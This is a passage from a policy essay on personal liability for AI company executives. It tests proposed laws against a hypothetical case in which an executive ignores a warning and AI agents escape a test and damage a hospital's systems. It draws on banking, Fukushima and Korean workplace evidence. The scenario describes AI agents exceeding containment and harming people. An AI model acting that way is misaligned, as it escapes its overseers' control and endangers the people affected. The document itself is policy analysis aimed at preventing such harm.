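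"Inadequately" funding a safety team is much vaguer. A law could compare the budget with what the team formally requested, but teams would soon learn to request more.

### Lawsuits and investigations so far

Private plaintiffs have already named AI executives as defendants. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in California. They allege that OpenAI cut short safety testing of its GPT-4o model to release the model before a rival's launch. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her, also sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that Altman personally overrode safety objections.

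These are allegations, and OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. The difference between the two claims matters because American courts do not usually hold an officer liable just for running the company. The plaintiff has to show that the officer personally took part in the wrong. Overriding an objection fits that rule much better than never asking whether anyone had objected, because overriding is an act.

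Government inquiries have focused on the company. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, dated 24 August 2026, relies on consumer-protection law. Slabe notes that it followed a demand from 15 states for records and tighter controls. Consumer law is poorly suited to this, because the May sighting and the decision of 27 June would matter most if OpenAI had told customers that its testing was secure.

Hawley has come closer to accusing OpenAI of ignoring its own warnings. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, he called the test "reckless", and said the same of the company's reported failure to contain the incident once it was discovered. A senator's letter can embarrass a company and bring documents to light, but it cannot impose a penalty.

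### Marsh's case under the new rules

The table applies the main laws and proposals to Marsh, assuming that each was in force when she read the email.

| Law or proposal | What it punishes | Her company | Marsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Breaking the framework, or failing to report or publish | Up to $1 million for a first violation, if her silence broke the framework | Nothing |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Causing catastrophic harm | Damages only if the hospital's crash counts as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Nothing |
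| Slabe's offence | Causing harm without reasonable precautions | Probably guilty, if one death meets the threshold | Nothing |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Building a banned system, or breaking the pause | Dissolution if it was doing either, whatever happened at the hospital | Up to 20 years on the same condition |
| Hawley and Murphy bill | Running an agent known to be a hacking danger, or building one without reasonable safeguards | Probably liable | Possibly guilty as an operator |
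| Tsetis's proposal | Knowingly running serious risks or ignoring warnings | Liable alongside its leaders | Liable for ignoring the warning |

If the patient had lived, Slabe's offence might no longer apply, because the remaining harm could fall below the threshold. The Hawley and Murphy bill would still cover the damage to the hospital's computers, and the state laws would still penalise a breach of the framework. If the agents had left the hospital's systems without damaging anything, the only penalty might be the one for breaching the framework, and it would apply only if the company had promised in writing to act on warnings like the one Marsh received.

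## Whether personal consequences change behaviour

The threat of a penalty would have helped the hospital patient only if it had made Helen Marsh answer the engineers' email. In the simplest economic model of deterrence, a penalty deters misconduct when its size, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, exceeds the gain.

### The price of ignoring a warning

Suppose Marsh will make $20 million on her shares if the next model comes out on time, and pausing the evaluation would delay it. One law punishes her only if serious harm follows. If the chance of harm is 10%, and prosecutors would then have a 20% chance of proving their case, the chance of a penalty is 2% (0.1 × 0.2). Another law punishes her for ignoring a written warning, whether or not harm follows. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the emailed warning and a 60% chance of then proving that she ignored it, the chance of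 a penalty is 30% (0.5 × 0.6).

| What triggers the penalty | Chance of a penalty | Size needed to outweigh $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2% | More than $1 billion |
| Failure to act | 30% | More than about $67 million |

Very few people could pay $1 billion. If Marsh's total wealth is $50 million, including her $20 million gain, her expected loss is at most $1 million under the law on harm and $15 million under the law on inaction, both less than her gain.

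Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that a company's liability is effectively capped at what it can pay, while a serious AI disaster could cost more than the $125 billion of damage done by Hurricane Katrina. He proposes making rival AI companies cover the excess, with the riskiest paying most, so that they have a reason to watch each other. Companies might take more risks if rivals shared the bill, so he would normally make the responsible company use up its own money first. His plan would leave more money for victims, but it would not hold individual managers personally liable.

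Other sanctions can take things that a fine cannot. A clawback recovers the $20 million gain, and a ban from senior posts takes future income from Marsh. If a ten-year ban cost her $5 million a year, the ban and the clawback together would cost her $70 million. A 30% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $21 million, just enough to outweigh the gain. At a 2% chance, the expected loss is only $1.4 million. Prison frightens people whatever their wealth, but courts require stronger proof to impose it, which can make it less likely.

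Few people make decisions by multiplying these numbers. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, although most of their evidence comes from ordinary crime. An executive may also be sure her own project is safe. If Marsh thinks the chance of harm is one in a thousand, a penalty that depends on harm will hardly worry her. A penalty for ignoring the email can deter her however small she thinks the danger is, which is probably its greatest advantage.

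### Who pays in practice

Even a penalty of the right size may cost the executive nothing. Companies usually promise to pay their directors' and officers' legal costs and liabilities, which is known as indemnification. They also buy insurance for cases in which they cannot pay. Delaware law, for example, does not let a company reimburse directors for damages they owe to the company itself, but it lets the company buy insurance against those damages. Insurers paid the whole settlement in the first Boeing case.

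Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, tried to count every case since 1980 in which outside directors (those without a management job) of American public companies had paid damages or legal expenses themselves. Public records rarely show who paid, so the researchers also interviewed lawyers at 91 firms, along with insurers and brokers. They found 13 cases in 26 years, 10 of which involved failures of oversight. By comparison, shareholders filed more than 3,200 federal securities suits between 1991 and 2004 alone.

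The two best-known cases of directors paying personally followed the accounting scandals at WorldCom and Enron. Twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million between them, and ten Enron directors paid $13 million, plus $1.5 million in a separate case about employees' pensions. The lead plaintiffs insisted on personal payments because they wanted to send a message to other boards. Most of the other cases involved small companies and attracted little or no publicity, so they can hardly have deterred anyone else.

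Black and colleagues concluded that a well-insured outside director was at serious risk of paying personally only when four conditions were all met: the company was insolvent, the likely damages exceeded the insurance, the legal claim was unusually strong, and the people most to blame were rich enough to be worth pursuing. In a companion paper, they found that outside directors rarely paid in other countries either.

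The count of payments ends in 2005 and leaves out executives, who are closer to the decisions and easier to blame. It also doesn't measure fear of liability. Black and colleagues report that this fear had long led candidates to turn down board seats, although the actual risk was tiny. Exaggerated fear can deter directors for a while, but their lawyers will soon correct it.

Lawmakers can stop some penalties from being passed on. When British regulators fine individuals, they forbid firms and insurers to pay the fines, and American securities rules bar listed companies from reimbursing executives for certain clawed-back pay. Marsh could not pass on a ban or a prison sentence to anyone else. A law for AI executives could follow the British rule on fines but still let companies pay for a legal defence. Without that help, an innocent manager might have to settle because she could not afford to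 defend herself.

### Few cases under the British regime

About 95% of the firms surveyed for the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were describing their own conduct to their supervisor and were not compared with firms outside the regime.

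Enforcement has been sparse. The FCA opened two investigations of individuals under the regime in 2016, seven in 2017, eight in 2018, 11 in 2019 and nine in the first nine months of 2020. Early in the regime, the FCA counted 34 investigations involving senior managers, when the rules covered 811 banks and similar firms, 546 insurers and about 48,000 other firms. Most of the other firms had only recently come under the rules, so the ratio exaggerates how rare investigations were.

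Even when regulators investigated senior managers, they seldom penalised them. According to Mondaq, 20 of the 24 closed investigations ended without formal action. If regulators investigated one serious lapse in ten, an invented but generous figure, and took formal action in one in six of those investigations, a manager's chance of facing action would be about 1.7%, slightly below the 2% in Marsh's case.

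GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* identifies that manager as Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, whom regulators fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns. Because Staley was fined for something he did, the 2023 fine on Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, is a better test of penalties for inaction. Abarca's fine was £81,620, reduced because he settled early. The regulators had fined TSB itself £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

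If British bankers do behave better, fear of a fine is unlikely to be the main reason. The statements of responsibilities may matter more, since a manager who has signed for an area can't easily assume that a colleague is looking after it. Investigations also hurt people whom regulators never punish. An AI project could copy the statements with little effort, but it shouldn't expect them to restrain someone who stands to gain $20 million by ignoring them.

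### Certification and earnings

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required American executives to certify their companies' accounts since 2002. Managers can inflate a year's reported profit by choosing favourable accounting estimates, or by changing the business itself, such as by cutting research or offering discounts that bring sales forward. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that manipulation through accounting estimates rose until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through business decisions rose after the law passed.

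Personal certification may have contributed to both changes. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also tightened audits and internal controls, and the collapse of Enron had frightened everyone, so nobody can isolate the effect of the signature. Still, the pattern fits how a sensible executive would respond: she would stop the conduct she must certify and find another way to hit her target. If Marsh had to sign a weekly certificate about written warnings, she might encourage her engineers to phone her instead. The rule would therefore have to cover spoken warnings too, and let the engineer record them.

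### Workplace deaths in South Korea

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act comes closer to criminal liability for failing to prevent harm. If a worker dies because a senior manager neglected the act's safety duties, the manager faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000). The act took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 workers, and two years later for those with five to 49. The labour ministry's figures for deaths in accidents it investigated allow a rough comparison. The ministry divides construction sites by project value.

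| Year | Deaths at larger workplaces | Deaths at smaller workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 248 | 435 |
| 2022 | 256 | 388 |
| 2023 | 244 | 354 |
| 2024 | 250 | 339 |

Deaths barely changed at the larger workplaces, which the act covered from the start. They fell by 22% at the smaller ones, most of which it did not cover until 2024. The act's supporters had hoped for the opposite. The comparison is crude because it uses the number of deaths rather than the death rate, a slump in construction may have reduced work on small sites, and small employers may have prepared early. Still, there is no sign here of a large benefit in the first three years.

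Slow enforcement is one possible explanation. The National Assembly's research service reported in August 2025 that investigators had not finished about 73% of the cases opened under the act, and that judges had suspended about 86% of the prison sentences. A manager could reasonably conclude that few people convicted would serve the act's minimum sentence of a year in prison. Many large companies also appointed chief safety officers. Some of these officers gained real authority over safety, but critics suspected that others were there to take the blame for the chief executive.

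### TEPCO and the tsunami

Korean workplaces have hundreds of fatal accidents a year, so researchers can eventually use statistics to determine whether the act works. Catastrophes are too rare for that, which leaves only court cases to study. The cases closest to an AI disaster are those against the managers of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

In 2002 a Japanese government research body concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along a stretch of seabed that included the area off Fukushima. It estimated the chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and about 6% for any particular section. In 2008, calculations for TEPCO based on that assessment gave a maximum tsunami height of 15.7 metres. Four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground 10 metres high.

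On 10 June 2008, TEPCO's engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining a tsunami assessment for the Fukushima Daiichi plant to Sakae Muto, an executive in the nuclear division. They estimated that a wall would have to be about 10 metres high to keep the water out on its own. Muto then decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the assessment before TEPCO committed to construction. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

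Public prosecutors declined to charge anyone. *News Watch*, published by CNIC, a group critical of nuclear power, recounts that a citizens' panel voted twice to overrule them, so court-appointed lawyers prosecuted Muto and two other former executives. The charges included the deaths of 44 hospital patients after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. The third defendant had died by then.

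The prosecution argued that TEPCO's executives should have shut the plant until its defences were ready, not that the company could have finished a sea wall by 2011. *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (前田, 2025) explains that the appeal court required a high degree of foreseeability because closing a plant is a drastic step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity. The Supreme Court agreed that the 2002 assessment had not shown a tsunami above the plant's 10-metre ground level to be a realistic enough possibility.

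TEPCO's shareholders had more success at first. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in a civil case to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). The total covered 7.08 trillion yen in compensation to victims, 4.62 trillion for decontamination and 1.62 trillion for decommissioning. This was more than any four executives could pay. One died during the appeal, and his heir accepted the inheritance on terms that limited any payment to the estate's value.

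In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled the whole award. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the High Court, too, found the tsunami unforeseeable. Under the judgment published by the Courts of Japan, the executives could be liable only if the danger was concrete enough to oblige them to order a shutdown, because new defences would probably not have been ready in time. The research body had rated the reliability of its own estimate C on a scale from A to D, and the nuclear regulator had not ordered TEPCO to act on the assessment. Even the engineers who briefed Muto had wanted the work mainly to get through a regulatory review, and had felt no urgency about the tsunami.

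Experts had taken the danger fairly seriously. In a 2004 survey, six earthquake specialists gave an average weight of 60% to the view that such earthquakes could occur anywhere in the zone, and 40% to the view that they could occur only where they had before. The specialists were judging whether such an earthquake was possible off Fukushima, not whether one was imminent. A contractor's analysis the same year put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at one of the reactors slightly below one in 100,000 a year. A later analysis, which TEPCO received only after the disaster, put it slightly below one in 10,000.

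If the loss is the 2022 award, those two estimates imply expected costs of about $1 million and $10 million a year. That is too little to justify closing a plant, but it could easily justify cheaper protection. Japan Atomic Power, which runs the Tokai No. 2 plant farther down the coast, appears to have added waterproof doors and flood barriers from December 2008 with the same assessment in mind. The Tokyo High Court did not think this showed that anyone there had foreseen a disaster, but a manager can have good reason to waterproof a building without foreseeing one.

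Kōichi Kusano, a Supreme Court judge, agreed with the acquittals, but 前田 quotes his view that prosecutors might instead have charged the executives with failing to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the government. Reporting a number takes almost no effort, so requiring it should take much weaker evidence than requiring a shutdown. It is less clear that a report would have saved anyone, since the regulator had already let TEPCO put off using the 2002 assessment once.

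The same reasoning would apply in an AI company. If Marsh's only legal duty were to close the whole research programme, one alarming email might not trigger it. Separate duties to pass the email on, to pause one evaluation for an hour and to investigate could each have their own, lower threshold.

In the Courts of Japan judgment, the court also refused to relax the test because of the severity of a nuclear accident, but it suggested that power company directors should face a heavier duty now that Fukushima has happened. Imposing a heavier duty only after a disaster would be too late for AGI development, where the first disaster might be unrecoverable. According to Arab News Japan (2025), one of the plaintiffs promised to appeal to the Supreme Court.

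### Judging the decision or the result

The courts asked what TEPCO's executives could have known. In related experiments, psychologists have told some people that they would have to justify how they made a decision, and others that only the result would count. The distinction matters for the reviews Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, which would judge how a decision was made.

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) reports an experiment in which business students decided whether to put more money into a disappointing product. Those who expected to be judged on how they made the decision were less inclined to keep investing than those who expected to be judged on the outcome. A research director who has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run faces the same temptation to keep spending.

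*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of this kind of research, found that accountability often makes people defend views they already hold or adopt whatever view their audience seems to want. It is most likely to encourage careful, self-critical thinking when people know, before they decide, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and process and whose own opinion they don't know. An AI company's board rarely meets the last condition, because the people who answer to it usually know when it wants to launch.

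Later work is less favourable to judging process alone. Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for their reasoning process, and their advantage grew over time. Those accountable for process were better at sharing useful knowledge. Holding people accountable for both preserved much of each benefit.

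The forecasters got regular feedback because their questions had answers within months. Human extinction can happen only once, so people can't learn to predict it from repeated feedback. An AI project could still score smaller predictions by their results, such as whether the next model will cross a reporting threshold, and judge decisions about catastrophic risk by how they were made.

Muto's decision shows how easily a process can look sound. He asked questions, commissioned outside experts and followed a plan that drew no objection from the specialists consulted. The Tokyo High Court found nothing unreasonable in that. A stricter reviewer would also have asked what protected the plant while the experts were working. When a decision owner at an AI company responds to a warning by ordering more research, the company should require a written explanation of what will provide protection until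 the research is finished.

### Defensive, hidden and misplaced decisions

The risk of personal consequences can make people protect themselves instead of the public. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests or avoiding risky patients. The doctors had an interest in complaining about lawsuits, so the figure may be too high. British parliamentarians heard similar concerns about finance. According to Addleshaw Goddard, unclear personal liability may be discouraging some financial firms from using AI.

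In an AI project, the law is meant to produce some defensive decisions. A decision owner who halts a frontier training run because she fears prison may be doing what legislators wanted. Her fear is much less useful if it leads her to spend the pause collecting legal opinions, or to refuse to let a defensive security team use a model that could fix dangerous software.

Concealment is more dangerous because it removes the evidence on which everyone else depends. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data* reported that the utility's president and chairperson resigned in September 2026, after the company admitted to years of manipulated earthquake data for two reactors. The case shows that a utility could keep false safety data for years after Fukushima, and that people can lose their posts without a court finding of wrongdoing. It does not prove that fear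 of liability caused the manipulation.

Danish aviation offers a better way to get staff to report problems. In 2001 Denmark protected air traffic controllers and others from punishment for most incidents they reported, and made it an offence not to report them. Reports to its air traffic control service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer, and because Denmark made both changes at once, their effects can't be separated. But such a large increase strongly suggests that staff had not been reporting freely before.

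A company under pressure may also look for someone expendable to blame. The risk is greatest when a law holds "the responsible person" liable but lets the company decide afterwards who that was. Naming the decision owner in advance makes this harder, although a company can still give a junior manager the title of head of safety. Regulators could check her budget, her pay and whether she has ever stopped any work. If she earns less than the engineers she is supposed to overrule, she probably isn't in charge.

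Good candidates may refuse a post that carries a risk of prison. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, American companies paid their directors more and appointed fewer serving executives from other companies (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2009, *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors*). Boards still found members, but some of the new ones may have known less about running a business. AI projects have far fewer qualified people to choose from. If only 50 people can judge whether a frontier model is safe and half of them refuse the job, the replacements may miss the danger. Clear duties, a paid legal defence and protection for honest mistakes should persuade more qualified people to accept than a higher salary would.

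### Harm that happens only once

Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. For the worst of these, liability after the event can do almost nothing to deter directors, however large it is, because no penalty can be enforced if the disaster destroys the courts or kills the defendant. An executive who isn't afraid of dying in a catastrophe won't be more afraid of a fine afterwards. She may also expect to retire rich long before anything goes wrong.

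The evidence from British banking, American accounts and Korean workplaces applies only partly to AI companies. All three regimes deal with events common enough for managers to learn from other people's punishments, and even there, the rarely enforced penalties have no clear record of success. An AI company's position is much closer to that of TEPCO's managers, who faced a rare danger with disputed science and expensive remedies. Their case shows how hard it is to convict people for failing to predict something that had never happened at their own plant, though one disaster can't show how other executives would have behaved under a stricter law.

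The Danish experience is more useful because it concerns reports of small incidents, which will be common at AI companies. A regulator can check whether a manager passed on a warning, answered it within a day or ordered a required pause, without waiting for anyone to be hurt. Suppose inspectors examine a random fifth of all written warnings each quarter, and Marsh ignores one warning every quarter. Over a year, they have a 59% chance of finding at least one of the four (1 − 0.8⁴). If they can prove every case they find, the penalty needed to outweigh her $20 million falls to about $34 million. A clawback and a three-year ban would be enough, since together they would cost her $35 million, which she could afford.
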